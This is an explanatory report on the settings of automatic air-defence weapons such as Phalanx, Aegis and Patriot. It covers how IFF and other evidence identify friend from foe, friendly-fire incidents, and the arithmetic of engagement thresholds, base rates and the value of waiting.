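# Choosing the settings of automatic defensive weapons when targets may be friendly

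## What automatic defensive systems are there, and what can be set on them?

Automatic defensive weapons are guns and missile launchers that a computer can aim and fire at incoming aircraft, missiles or rockets without a person approving each shot. Navies mount them on warships, and armies place them around airfields, ports and headquarters. They spread from about 1980, mostly because anti-ship missiles, and later ballistic missiles, left crews too little time to aim and fire by hand.

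Someone has to decide beforehand how much an automatic defensive weapon may do alone. If it is off, a missile may get through and kill the people it was there to protect, but if it is on and free to fire, it may shoot down a friendly aircraft or an airliner, because its computer works from radar echoes and a few other signals that do not always reveal whose aircraft it has detected. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a course presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Bertuccelli (2004) roughly estimated that failing to launch from a Patriot, a ground-based missile battery, could lead to thousands of deaths, and launching at a friendly aircraft to fewer than ten. The second figure is about right for a fighter crew, but an airliner carries hundreds of people, so the comparison depends a good deal on what else is flying nearby.

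### Why the weapons fire automatically

A missile that flies low over the sea stays below a ship's horizon until it is quite close, and a more powerful radar does not help. Radar waves bend slightly downwards in the atmosphere, which engineers usually allow for by treating the Earth as a third larger than it is. With both heights in metres, the distance in kilometres at which a radar at height h₁ can first detect an object at height h₂ is then roughly

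d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

For a radar 20 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 28 km. A missile travelling at 300 m/s, a little under the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and one travelling at 850 m/s covers it in about 32 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding, because the ship has to stop the missile some way out. The U.S. Army (2020), in its field manual on air and missile defence, uses the term keep-out range for the distance at which a hit still prevents the attacking weapon from having its effect. Suppose, with invented but reasonable numbers, that the crew wants to hit the missile 10 km away with an interceptor that averages 1,000 m/s. The slower attacker reaches the 10 km mark after about 59 seconds and the interceptor takes 10 seconds to get there, so the ship must fire within 49 seconds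 of the earliest possible detection. Against the faster attacker, it must fire within about 11 seconds.

In that interval, the radar first detects an echo that might be an object. Successive echoes build up a track, the record of the object's position, speed, height and heading over time. Classification then determines what kind of object it is. For example, something small, fast and very low is more likely a cruise missile than a helicopter. Identification determines whether it is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, partly with the help of IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. The U.S. Army treats classification as a part of identification, but the two are worth separating because a defence can get one right and the other wrong, or can establish that a track is a fighter jet without knowing whose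 it is.

The unit then works out what the object is heading for, when it will arrive and which launcher or gun should take it. Next, it decides whether to fire and, if it does, assesses whether the shot worked. If there is time, the unit can fire once and look at the result before deciding whether to fire again. If there isn't, it may fire two missiles almost together, which uses more ammunition and leaves no chance to reconsider between shots.

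Bertuccelli's presentation also gives rough timings for a Patriot crew to complete such a sequence: 20 seconds for detection and for reports from other sensors, 10 to 60 seconds for two people to verify and identify the target, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the missile. The total of 50 to 100 seconds is shorter than the three-to-seven-minute flight of the Iraqi ballistic missiles he had in mind, but much longer than the 11 seconds available against the fast missile. These are classroom estimates for a land battery and a poor guide to any particular ship, but the gap for the fast missile is so wide that better figures would hardly change the conclusion.

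By the same formula, an airliner at 10,000 m comes over the horizon of that 20 m mast at about 430 km. If the radar reaches that far and the airliner flies straight at the ship at 250 m/s, the crew has nearly half an hour. The argument from time is therefore strong for sea-skimming and ballistic missiles but weak for high-flying aircraft detected far away, which include most of the civilian aircraft a defence could hit by mistake.

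### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx is a ship's last line of defence, a radar-directed gun for whatever has got past the longer-range weapons. The Federation of American Scientists says the mount searches, tracks, evaluates threats, fires and assesses kills without help from the ship's other systems, and has a manual override (FAS). The manufacturer's brochure, General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), lists two firing rates for the 20 mm gun, 3,000 and 4,500 rounds a minute. It also advertises Phalanx as the only close-in gun in service that can do the whole sequence autonomously. The comparison is the seller's, but other public descriptions agree that Phalanx can operate autonomously. Its targets now include helicopters, small aircraft and fast boats as well as missiles, so more innocent objects resemble something it is meant to hit.

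Aegis joins a ship's large radar, command computers and missile launchers into one system. The U.S. Navy's public fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as running "from detection to kill" with a capacity of more than 100 tracks. An older Navy training text, *Fire Control Systems*, divides it into nine elements, seven of which have their own sophisticated computer programs, and describes it as the first Navy system capable of a fully automatic reaction to intense air attack. Operators control the main programs through what the Navy calls doctrine statements, which are rules entered in advance that define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions.

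Patriot is the U.S. Army's main air and missile defence system. According to *Patriot*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, 18 countries operate the system, and a typical battery has a radar, an engagement control station, several launch stations and support vehicles. The crew sits in the control station. In Bertuccelli's outline, a tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, and an assistant helps with the track information and fires the missile. Their screen shows friendly tracks in green, unknown tracks in amber and hostile tracks in red.

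Patriot has two engagement modes, semi-automatic and automatic. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, writes that the semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than the earlier Hawk missile system. The automatic mode was a much bigger step, with engagement logic that came from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit and everyone would accept a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode at all. Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot a role against ballistic missiles, for which semi-automatic operation was too slow, and crews used the automatic mode in combat in the 1991 Gulf War.

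### What people can set

The first setting is whether the weapon is off, on standby or ready to fire. An army can prescribe this for a whole force at once. The U.S. Army does so with "alert states", which specify how many people must be at their posts, how the equipment is configured and what the radars may emit. Patriot launchers have their own standby and ready settings, separate from the battery's mode.

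Another setting is the operating mode. Phalanx has a manual mode, in which the system recommends firing and an operator fires the gun, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. Patriot has semi-automatic and automatic engagement modes, and a separate choice between manual and automatic identification. A mode can apply to only some kinds of target. Hawley describes batteries set to automatic only for ballistic missiles, which is sensible as long as the system classifies targets correctly. If it mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile, it handles the aircraft in automatic mode too.

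Target criteria determine which tracks count as targets. The U.S. Army lets commanders declare an aircraft hostile if it begins to attack, appears to be in an attack posture or fails to give an appropriate friendly code. Less evidence is needed to declare a ballistic missile hostile, because its trajectory is distinctive and almost nothing friendly follows a similar one. Sectors limit where a weapon may engage. For Patriot, a battalion normally sets a left and a right limit as compass bearings, and the battery engages targets as they appear between them. In principle, a commander can use these limits to keep a weapon from firing across a friendly airfield's approach path, but another defence must then cover that direction.

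Doctrine statements combine several of these choices into a rule. In an invented example, the system might assign a missile and fire if a track is inbound, below 100 m, faster than 250 m/s and has not answered IFF. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, requires a description of how people enter such doctrine by hand to "adjust and select" a combat system's automated reactions. The person who writes the rule is deciding about a class of tracks, perhaps hours before anything appears on the radar, and cannot inspect every object that will later meet its conditions.

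Operators can also stop these systems. Phalanx has an override, and a Patriot operator can halt an engagement before launch or abort the missile in flight. Stopping a gun only prevents further firing, because rounds already in the air can't be aborted. At 75 rounds a second, a gun can fire many rounds during even a short delay in reaching the switch.

Above all of these sit orders that bind the crew. American and allied forces use three standard ones, known as weapons control statuses:

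- Under *weapons free*, a unit may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly.
- Under *weapons tight*, it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile.
- Under *weapons hold*, it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

Moving from free to tight changes only how unknown tracks are treated, and these are the difficult cases. The U.S. Army counts weapons control status as one part of its rules of engagement, the orders stating when and against what a unit may fire. The right of self-defence applies under every status, so a unit under "hold" may still fire to defend itself. The order does not change the weapon's settings by itself. A crew that receives "weapons tight" has to choose modes and criteria that produce that behaviour, and an automatic weapon will fire according to what they entered, even if it does not match the order.

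Patriot batteries normally work within a chain of commanders who can authorise engagements. That chain generally does not apply to the Army's short-range Avenger missiles or its guns against rockets and mortars. There is too little time to consult higher commanders about these targets, so the rules delegate the decision to the lowest level.

### Off, consent, veto and automatic

Mode names differ from system to system, and "automatic" on one panel may not mean the same as on another. The modes are easier to compare by what a person has to do, or can still do, before the weapon fires. When set to *off*, the system cannot fire. Under *consent*, it fires only if a person approves. Under *veto*, it fires unless a person stops it. Under *automatic*, it fires and nobody has a usable chance to stop it. Bertuccelli calls the middle two settings management by consent and management by exception, and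 Hawley writes of operators "in the loop" and "on the loop".

| | Phalanx | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Power off or gun on standby | Launchers disabled | Launchers on standby |
| Consent | Manual mode: the system recommends, an operator fires | Rules that stop short of firing, so that a person must order the shot | Semi-automatic mode |
| Veto | Automatic mode, with an operator watching and time to override | Rules that include firing, with time for a person to stop it | Automatic mode, with time to halt the engagement or abort the missile |
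| Automatic | Automatic mode, with no time to override | The same rules, with no time to stop them | Automatic mode, with no time to halt or abort |

*Fire Control Systems* gives no mode names for Aegis, so that column is inferred from how doctrine statements work. Other ship systems have similar modes. The training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes one of them, SSDS, which combines data from several sensors and then either displays a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself.

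Whether a weapon is under veto or fully automatic, the last two rows of the table, depends on how much time the target leaves and what the operator can do in that time, not on a switch. Suppose the computer in the worked example needs five seconds to form a reliable track. The operator then has about 44 seconds to look, think and intervene before the last useful moment to fire at the slow missile, but only about six seconds for the fast one. The mode is the same in both cases, and if the computer fires as soon as it has its track, the operator gets neither interval. Training also matters. Hawley calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

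Settings can also combine in ways their users do not expect. When a Patriot battery is in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, an order to bring the launchers to ready will fire a missile if a track already meets the firing criteria. The combination looks cautious because nothing can fire until somebody gives that order. Hawley reports that one of the 2003 shootdowns happened this way, when the officer who gave the order meant only to prepare.

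## How does a defence tell friend from enemy, and where does that fail?

Under any setting, a weapon or its crew acts on the label attached to a track, so a wrong label can kill people even when everyone has followed orders.

A defence can misclassify a target, as when a computer classifies a returning fighter as a missile, or misidentify it, as when a crew takes that fighter for an enemy's. A better radar mostly helps with classification, because it can measure speed and shape more finely. The Defense Science Board (1996), a committee that advises the Pentagon, pointed out in a report on combat identification that both sides in a regional war may fly F-16s or Mirages, so speed and shape may not show which side an aircraft belongs to.

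The Board described identification as a process in which a person or a computer combines indications from different sources, each probably right, into a single label. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, which covers an Army briefing on friendly fire in Iraq and Afghanistan, explains that armies divide the methods into two groups. Positive identification generally uses electronic means, such as radar and IFF. Procedural identification relies on agreed behaviour, such as flying home through an area that planners have set aside for friendly aircraft. Positive identification can still be wrong, and the Army said in the briefing that positive electronic means had shown "low reliability".

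### Challenge and reply

IFF dates from the Second World War, when radar crews could suddenly detect aircraft at great distances without being able to tell whose they were. Today an interrogator on the ground, a ship or another aircraft sends a challenge at 1030 MHz, and a transponder answers at 1090 MHz. Military and civil aircraft share these frequencies but use different message formats, called modes:

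- *Mode 1* is an old military mode without encryption. The transponder returns a short code that the crew has set.
- *Modes 3/A, C and S* serve air traffic control. They give an aircraft's identity code and height, and Mode S also lets a controller address one aircraft at a time.
- *Mode 4*, from the 1960s, encrypts the challenge, so a transponder can answer correctly only if it holds the current key.
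- *Mode 5* is the replacement for Mode 4, with new encryption and a new signal.

In the mid-1990s the Defense Science Board counted about 14,500 military transponders and 183,000 civilian ones. Most aircraft with a transponder therefore could not answer a Mode 4 challenge.

This makes a reply and a silence very unequal as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of friendly military aircraft answer a Mode 4 challenge correctly, and that one enemy aircraft in a thousand somehow produces a valid answer. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A when B is true:

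P(reply | friend) ÷ P(reply | enemy) = 0.95 ÷ 0.001 = 950

P(silence | enemy) ÷ P(silence | friend) = 0.999 ÷ 0.05 ≈ 20

P(silence | enemy) ÷ P(silence | airliner) = 0.999 ÷ 1 ≈ 1

A valid Mode 4 reply is 950 times as likely from a friend as from an enemy, which is about as strong as evidence gets in air defence. Silence is about 20 times as likely from an enemy as from a friendly fighter, but the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile also depends on how many of the aircraft nearby are hostile (the next section does that calculation). Silence in Mode 4 does not help distinguish an enemy from an airliner.

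The Board wrote that an aircraft that does not reply is not a friend, "but not necessarily a hostile". Even that is a little too strong, because friends fall silent too, for several reasons:

| Cause of silence | Which aircraft it affects | Does another challenge help? |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder broken or switched off | One | No |
| Wrong, expired or missing codes | One, or a whole unit that loaded the same codes | No |
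| Reply lost to interference or to too many challenges | Those nearby, for a short time | Often |
| Faulty interrogator, or wrong codes in it | Every friendly aircraft that this unit challenges | Only from a different unit |
| No military transponder, as on airliners and small drones | The whole class | No |

A transponder can answer only so many challenges at once, so a friendly aircraft may stay silent when it receives too many. According to Government Executive, Army tests and exercises before 2003 had shown challenges overloading aircraft transponders. In 2003 a Patriot shot down a British Tornado whose IFF was silent, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg had faulty IFF when it shot down an American fighter in 2024. Crews may also switch IFF off if they think an enemy could use its signals to find them. The Defense Science Board considered this sensible where there are many enemy shooters,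 but most dangerous where there are many friendly ones.

Wrong codes contributed to one of the worst American cases, on 14 April 1994, when two U.S. Air Force F-15s enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. The fighters challenged the helicopters in Mode 1 and Mode 4. Air Force investigators found that the helicopter crews were using the Mode 1 code for flights outside the zone, because nobody had told them to change it inside. The investigators could not establish why the Mode 4 challenges also failed. The pilots flew past for a look and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-built helicopter. No automatic weapon was involved, but a missile battery using the same codes would have received the same answers and could not have checked by eye.

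After the investigation, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Shalikashvili, directed the forces to make full use of the system and monitor how it performed. The Board reported two years later, when Mode 4 was about thirty years old. It had still heard conflicting accounts of whether the system worked well in the field, and it asked for a thorough evaluation.

### What Mode 5 has improved

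*Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, from the 2014 financial year annual report of the Pentagon's testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), lists the main changes in Mode 5. It has more secure encryption, and its transponders wait a random time before replying so that answers from aircraft flying close together do not overlap. It also has a "lethal interrogation", a last challenge before firing that can draw a reply even from a transponder on standby. This removes one important cause of silence, but it does not help an aircraft with a broken transponder or no valid key, or an airliner.

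Getting the new mode to work took years. An earlier Pentagon test report, *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, recorded false targets, reliability below the required level and "track swapping". Track swapping is especially worrying because it can move a friendly label from the right aircraft to the wrong one.

In June 2013 the U.S. services and several allies tested their equipment together off the American east coast, flying 272 of 294 planned sorties. Most of the transponders and interrogators worked with one another, but DOT&E found deficiencies in how Patriot and Aegis handled interrogation, and both had to improve their use of the lethal interrogation. The details are in a classified report. The Aegis interrogator would not start at first because the published instructions were wrong, an error that could affect every ship whose crew followed them, rather than just one.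 Some command systems received Mode 5 identities but could not pass them on directly over Link 16, the military data link, because the services had implemented different versions of its message standard.

DOT&E wanted Patriot and Aegis to return for another joint test. The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not settle whether the corrections worked. *BAE Systems' new IFF system gains certification for USAF F-16* (Singsit, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a new combined interrogator and transponder had been certified. *BAE Systems' New IFF System Moves Toward F-16 Integration* (D'Urso, 2026) says the certification allows the unit to be fitted to the aircraft and tested there. Testing on the aircraft is still needed because a good transponder can perform badly once engineers have connected it to the aircraft's antennas and computers. NATO policy, as quoted in a document from the Italian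 Ministry of Defence (2025), calls for independent checks at both stages.

The most relevant recent test for Patriot is of its new radar, which the Army assessed between July and December 2024. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* reports low reliability, but the results against aircraft are in a classified report from April 2025. The public version does not mention IFF.

Certifying identification equipment has not stopped modern air forces from shooting down friendly aircraft. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a release from CENTCOM, the American command for the region, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences during an Iranian attack but gave no cause. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting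 Down US F-15s* cited unnamed people who suspected a Kuwaiti fighter rather than a ground battery. Without a published cause, the case can't be counted as evidence for or against Mode 5.

### Evidence that does not depend on a reply

A friendly aircraft can also report where it is. Units on Link 16 broadcast their identity and position, and a defence that receives the report looks for a radar track in the same place. The Defense Science Board explained that units on JTIDS, the radio system that then carried the link, found their positions relative to one another by comparing reported positions with the time each signal took to arrive. If two units knew their absolute positions, the others could work out theirs.

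This can go wrong when the computer matches a report to a track. An aircraft flying at 250 m/s moves 2.5 km in ten seconds. The computer can allow for that if the aircraft flies straight, but if it turns, or if another aircraft is close by, the computer may attach the friendly label to the wrong track. The Board proposed a further check, in which a unit about to fire announces the target's position and any friend there answers "don't shoot me" within a few seconds. There is time for this when an aircraft is detected far away, but with the fast sea-skimming missile in the earlier example, the check could use up most of the operator's six seconds.

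A position report also helps only if the battery receives it. A later Defense Science Board study, described in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), found that Patriot batteries in 2003 had little or no contact with the radar aircraft that were tracking friendly planes, and that a battery "can be very much alone". A missing position report therefore does not prove that an aircraft is an enemy, and neither does a missing IFF reply.

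An aircraft can be identified by its radar signature without its cooperation. The turning blades of a jet engine, for example, modulate the echo in a way that differs between engines, and a computer can compare the pattern with stored examples. A match can provide direct evidence that an aircraft is a type only the enemy flies, which a failure to reply to an identification signal never can. The Board strongly supported more work on such methods, but warned that many work only in limited situations and need large collections of examples, including friendly and neutral types. When both sides fly the same type, even a perfect match doesn't show which side the aircraft belongs to.

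Flight behaviour is weaker evidence, because crews have to guess why an aircraft is flying as it is. A damaged friendly fighter and an attacker may both fly fast and straight towards the airfield that a battery protects. The Board was particularly concerned about aircraft returning from over land to the area that Navy ships defend. They arrive from the enemy's direction, and some may be unable to follow the planned route home.

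In procedural identification, commanders assign corridors, heights and times to friendly aircraft, and a track that keeps to them is more likely to be a friend. The method works even when an aircraft's transponder has failed, which is why the Army's 2003 briefing recommended it. But a pilot may stray from the route, or a battery may have an out-of-date plan. An enemy can also fly down a corridor, so keeping to a planned route is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is friendly than a valid encrypted reply is.

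Commanders can require several kinds of evidence at once. In the 1991 Gulf War, a fighter pilot needed three things before firing: the absence of a friendly IFF reply, a positive sign that the aircraft was hostile, and confirmation from another source, such as a radar aircraft. No aircraft was lost to friendly fire. Some aircraft, including the F/A-18, lacked the equipment the rule required, so they could not take part in engagements under it. The Navy later planned to fit interrogators to 450 F/A-18s for more than $200 million.

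The Defense Science Board gave the rules only part of the credit. Iraq posed no significant threat from aircraft, so missile crews on the ground and at sea could stay at "weapons tight". When the services practised using fighters and missile batteries in the same airspace in the early 1990s, friendly-fire rates exceeded 30% in some tests. The Board thought that figure too high to take literally, and blamed it on a complicated procedure that nobody had practised enough. Still, the tests were closer than the war to the conditions in which an automatic defence would be needed.

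### Several indicators, one fault

Requiring three indicators protects friendly aircraft only to the extent that the indicators fail separately. Suppose each of three indicators wrongly points to "hostile" for 5% of friendly aircraft. If the errors are independent, all three are wrong together for

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or one friendly aircraft in 8,000. Now suppose that a single fault, such as a misaligned radar, accounts for part of that 5% by making all three wrong at once for 2% of aircraft. If c is the chance of the common fault and q the chance that an indicator fails for its own reasons, the chance of three wrong indications is

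c + (1 − c) × q³

Here c is 0.02 and q is about 0.03, so the result is almost exactly 0.02, or one aircraft in 50. The combination is about 160 times worse than before, even though each indicator is just as accurate. Adding a fourth indicator with the same weakness would hardly change the result.

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after take-off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the unit's crew had moved the launcher vehicle, which carries its own radar, and failed to realign it with north. The directions it displayed were wrong by 107 degrees, so the airliner seemed to be approaching the capital when it was leaving the airport. Canada and Ukraine criticised the Iranian investigation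 as incomplete, so its account of the whole chain of events needs some caution.

Such a fault is hard to notice because a radar that has its north wrong still measures distance, speed and height correctly, and still shows whether an object is approaching it. But it shows the object's position and heading wrongly on the map. With an error of 107 degrees, an aircraft 10 km away appears 2 × 10 × sin(53.5°), or about 16 km, from its true position, and its heading is also off by 107 degrees. An operator might see a track that appears to be outside the airline routes, not to have come from the airport and to be flying towards the city. All three reasons for suspicion would come from the same wrong angle. Checking the same screen again would show the same three things, but a bearing from another radar could expose the error.

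Repeated failures to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge may share one cause, so they can be weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile than they seem. If a friendly aircraft randomly fails one challenge in twenty, it should fail five in a row about three times in ten million. But if it has the wrong key, it will fail every time. Data links can also produce false agreement by copying labels. When one ship wrongly labels a track hostile and sends the label to two others, all three screens show the track as hostile although only one unit has judged the evidence. A crew needs to know where each label came from before it treats agreement as confirmation.

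### Small drones

Small drones are hard to classify because they can resemble birds or balloons on radar, and hard to identify because many carry no transponder. Fitting transponders to all of them would add weight and cost, and would crowd a frequency that airliners and military aircraft already share.

In late February 2026, the U.S. military used a laser to shoot down a U.S. Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) and Reuters (2026) date the incident to 25 February, while *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) dates it to 26 February. In a joint statement, the government called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace. Neither Altman and Newdick nor Funk and Toropin mention a transponder or say whether the laser was in an automatic mode, so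 the case is evidence about identification but not about automatic fire.

Two weeks earlier, CBP had used the same type of laser near El Paso on what it thought was a Mexican cartel's drone. Altman and Newdick cite several reports that the target was a party balloon, although Funk and Toropin write that nothing was hit. If it was a balloon, CBP made a classification error, whereas the Fort Hancock crew correctly identified a drone but was wrong about whose it was.

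Better sensors might have helped with the balloon, but the drone belonged to another agency of the same government, and members of Congress blamed poor coordination between agencies. The military kept using the laser and had disabled three more drones along the border by early September, according to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026). A shared, current list of government flights would provide procedural identification without new equipment on the drones. Keeping up with it would take some work because, officials told Congress, more than 27,000 drones came within 500 metres of the southern border in the second half of 2024, or about 150 a day.

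## When is firing on an uncertain target the smaller risk?

Identification is rarely certain, so whoever sets an automatic weapon has to choose how likely it must be that a target is hostile before the weapon fires. The right threshold depends mainly on how much harm hitting a friend would do compared with letting an attacker through.

### The engagement threshold

Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, L the loss if an attacker gets through, and F the loss if the defence hits a friend, which includes civilians. For now, losses are measured in expected deaths. Suppose a shot has the same chance h of hitting its target, whether hostile or friendly.

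Expected loss from firing = (1 − p) × h × F + p × (1 − h) × L

Expected loss from holding fire = p × L

Firing has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × h × F is less than p × h × L. The h cancels, which leaves

p ÷ (1 − p) > F ÷ L

The left side is the odds that the target is hostile. Firing is therefore the smaller risk when the probability that the target is hostile is above F ÷ (F + L), the engagement threshold.

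Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker that gets through kills 40 people on average. If a friendly target would be a fighter with a crew of two, F ÷ L is 0.05 and the threshold is just under 5%. If it would be an airliner with 200 people aboard, F ÷ L is 5 and the threshold is 83%. Often the weapon's crew doesn't know which of the two it might be, so F is an average. If nine in ten of the friendly aircraft that could produce such a track are fighters and one in ten is an airliner, F is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 200 = 21.8, of which airliners contribute 20, and the threshold is 35%.

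Real shots don't hit everything equally often. An airliner flying straight is an easier target than a manoeuvring missile, and another weapon may still stop an attacker that this one lets pass. Let f be the chance that a shot hits a friend, a the chance that it stops an attacker, and s the chance that a later layer of defence would stop the attacker anyway. The condition becomes

p ÷ (1 − p) > (f × F) ÷ (a × (1 − s) × L)

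With f at 0.9, a at 0.6 and s at 0.7, the right side is five times as large as before.

| Friend that the defence might hit | Threshold, equal hit chances, no later layer | Threshold, unequal hit chances and a later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter, crew of two | 5% | 20% |
| Airliner, 200 people | 83% | 96% |

The formula still leaves out the interceptor. A defence that is short of missiles should add the value of a wasted one to the loss from firing, which raises the threshold further.

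Armed forces have long followed something like this rule without writing it down. *Avoiding Fratricide* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), a study for the U.S. Congress, compared fighters defending an aircraft carrier with fighters defending a large area. A carrier is so valuable, and a single hit so damaging, that in wartime the Navy assumed an approaching aircraft was hostile unless the aircraft could show that it was friendly or at least harmless. Fighters defending a large area had more defences behind them and many dispersed targets to protect, so their pilots assumed an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they had positive evidence that it was hostile. A ship's close-in gun has no other defence behind it, so s is zero and the threshold is at its lowest. In air-defence training, the crews of the shortest-range weapons also made identification errors most often.

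### Base rates

The probability p has to reflect the base rate, which is the share of objects in the sky that are hostile. For the 30 days of the 2003 war in Iraq, the Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending, and about 41,000 sorties (single flights) by friendly aircraft. The odds that a given object was hostile, before considering any evidence about it, were therefore about 1 to 4,600.

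Suppose that enemies never answer IFF and that 1% of friendly flights fail to. Silence is then 100 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend, so it multiplies the odds by 100:

(9 ÷ 41,000) × 100 ≈ 0.022

If 1% of the 41,000 flights were silent, there were 410 silent friends and nine silent missiles, so only about 2% of the silent objects were hostile. That is below even the 5% threshold for a fighter. The 1% is an assumption and may be too low, because the Board wrote that the encrypted IFF of the time "performed very poorly". If 5% of friends had been silent, as in the earlier example, only about 0.4% of silent objects would have been hostile.

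Patriot could identify a ballistic missile by its trajectory, which is much stronger evidence than silence. But the same arithmetic applies to this classification. If the computer mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it reports about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so three in ten of the targets it classifies as missiles are friendly aircraft. To lower that share to about 4%, the computer must mistake only one flight in 100,000.

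Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in that war (the next section describes how), or only one per 20,500 sorties. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of which (18%) were mistakes, and called that rate unacceptable. But if Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and the batteries had engaged them all and made the same two errors, the rate would have been about 0.2% (two of 902) without the system being any safer for a pilot flying past it.

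A pilot needs to know the rate of friendly fire per flight, while a commander deciding how far to trust the label "hostile" needs the rate per engagement. It is often unclear what a friendly-fire figure is measured against. By the Office of Technology Assessment's count, friendly fire caused 35 of 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24%. The same 35 deaths equal well under 1% of the number of Iraqi soldiers killed, which was 20,000 or more.

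The 2003 counts are of sorties, not independent tracks, because several batteries could observe one flight and each could observe it repeatedly. With about 60 batteries deployed, the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, but those observations were not independent of one another either. Two errors are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if errors occurred at random, two would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly one in 6,000 flights to one in 170,000. The example of 900 missiles probably makes the system look better than it is, since crews under heavy attack have less time to check each track.

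Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, turned base rates into a rule for identification systems. Ralston worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. In the notation used here, a defence should declare a target hostile when

P(evidence | hostile) ÷ P(evidence | friend) > (friends ÷ hostiles) × (F ÷ L)

This is the earlier threshold, rearranged to put the base rate on the right-hand side. The base rate and the harm from each kind of error determine how strong the evidence must be, and the quality of the sensors determines how often it will be that strong.

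Ralston tried the rule on an imaginary system with four sources of evidence: IFF, radar signature, visual observation and reports over a data network. These could give 54 combinations of readings. He assumed that nine in ten targets were friendly and set F ÷ L at 9, so the evidence had to favour "hostile" by 81 to 1. Only two of the 54 combinations were that strong. The system would declare about 13% of hostile aircraft and about 0.06% of friendly ones to be hostile.

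He then raised the share of friends to 99%, as might happen after several days of successful air war. This raised the required ratio to 99 × 9, or 891, but on his figures even the combination of readings that pointed most strongly to a hostile aircraft reached only 270. The best rule was therefore never to declare anything hostile, although the sensors had not changed. He deliberately chose mediocre sensors, so the figures don't describe a real system, but a good system can have the same problem if hostile aircraft are rare enough.

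### The value of waiting

A defence can also wait and collect more evidence. During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a method for this, called sequential testing. Instead of fixing the number of observations beforehand, the tester updates the odds after each one and stops as soon as they are high enough or low enough to decide. If the observations are independent,

odds after n observations = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

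where each r is how many times likelier that observation is from an enemy than from a friend.

Suppose a battery starts from the 2003 odds and gets a new independent observation every three seconds, each three times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. After five observations, or 15 seconds, the odds that the target is an enemy pass 0.05, the level needed to justify firing if the friend would be a fighter. If it would be an airliner, the odds must reach 5, which takes ten observations, or 30 seconds. In the earlier shipboard example, the operator had about 44 seconds to watch the slow missile, enough to reach either level, but only six seconds to watch the fast one. Against the fast missile, the ship needs evidence that is strong at first sight, such as a speed and height that no friendly aircraft would have.

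Wald's tester could keep collecting observations indefinitely, but an air defence has a last useful moment to fire. As that moment approaches, the range of odds at which it makes sense to keep watching narrows to a single value, the engagement threshold, and the defence must either fire or let the target pass.

Waiting also has a price before then, because a ship that fires early may have time for a second shot. Suppose each shot stops an attacker 70% of the time, so two shots stop it 91% of the time. The target is equally likely to be hostile or friendly, and an attacker that gets through kills 40. If the ship waits, it has time for only one shot, but it gets the result of a further check that indicates "hostile" for 90% of attackers and 2% of friends. For simplicity, any friend it fires at is lost. The expected deaths are:

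| Friend that the ship might hit | Fire now | Wait for the check, then decide | Never fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter, crew of two | 2.8 | 7.0 | 20 |
| Airliner, 200 people | 101.8 | 9.4 | 20 |

Waiting for the check is much the best choice when the target may be an airliner, but it more than doubles the expected deaths when the target may be a fighter. In the fighter case, the probability of an attacker is still about 9% even after a "not hostile" result. That is above the threshold for firing, so the ship would fire whatever the result, and by waiting it would have given up its second shot.

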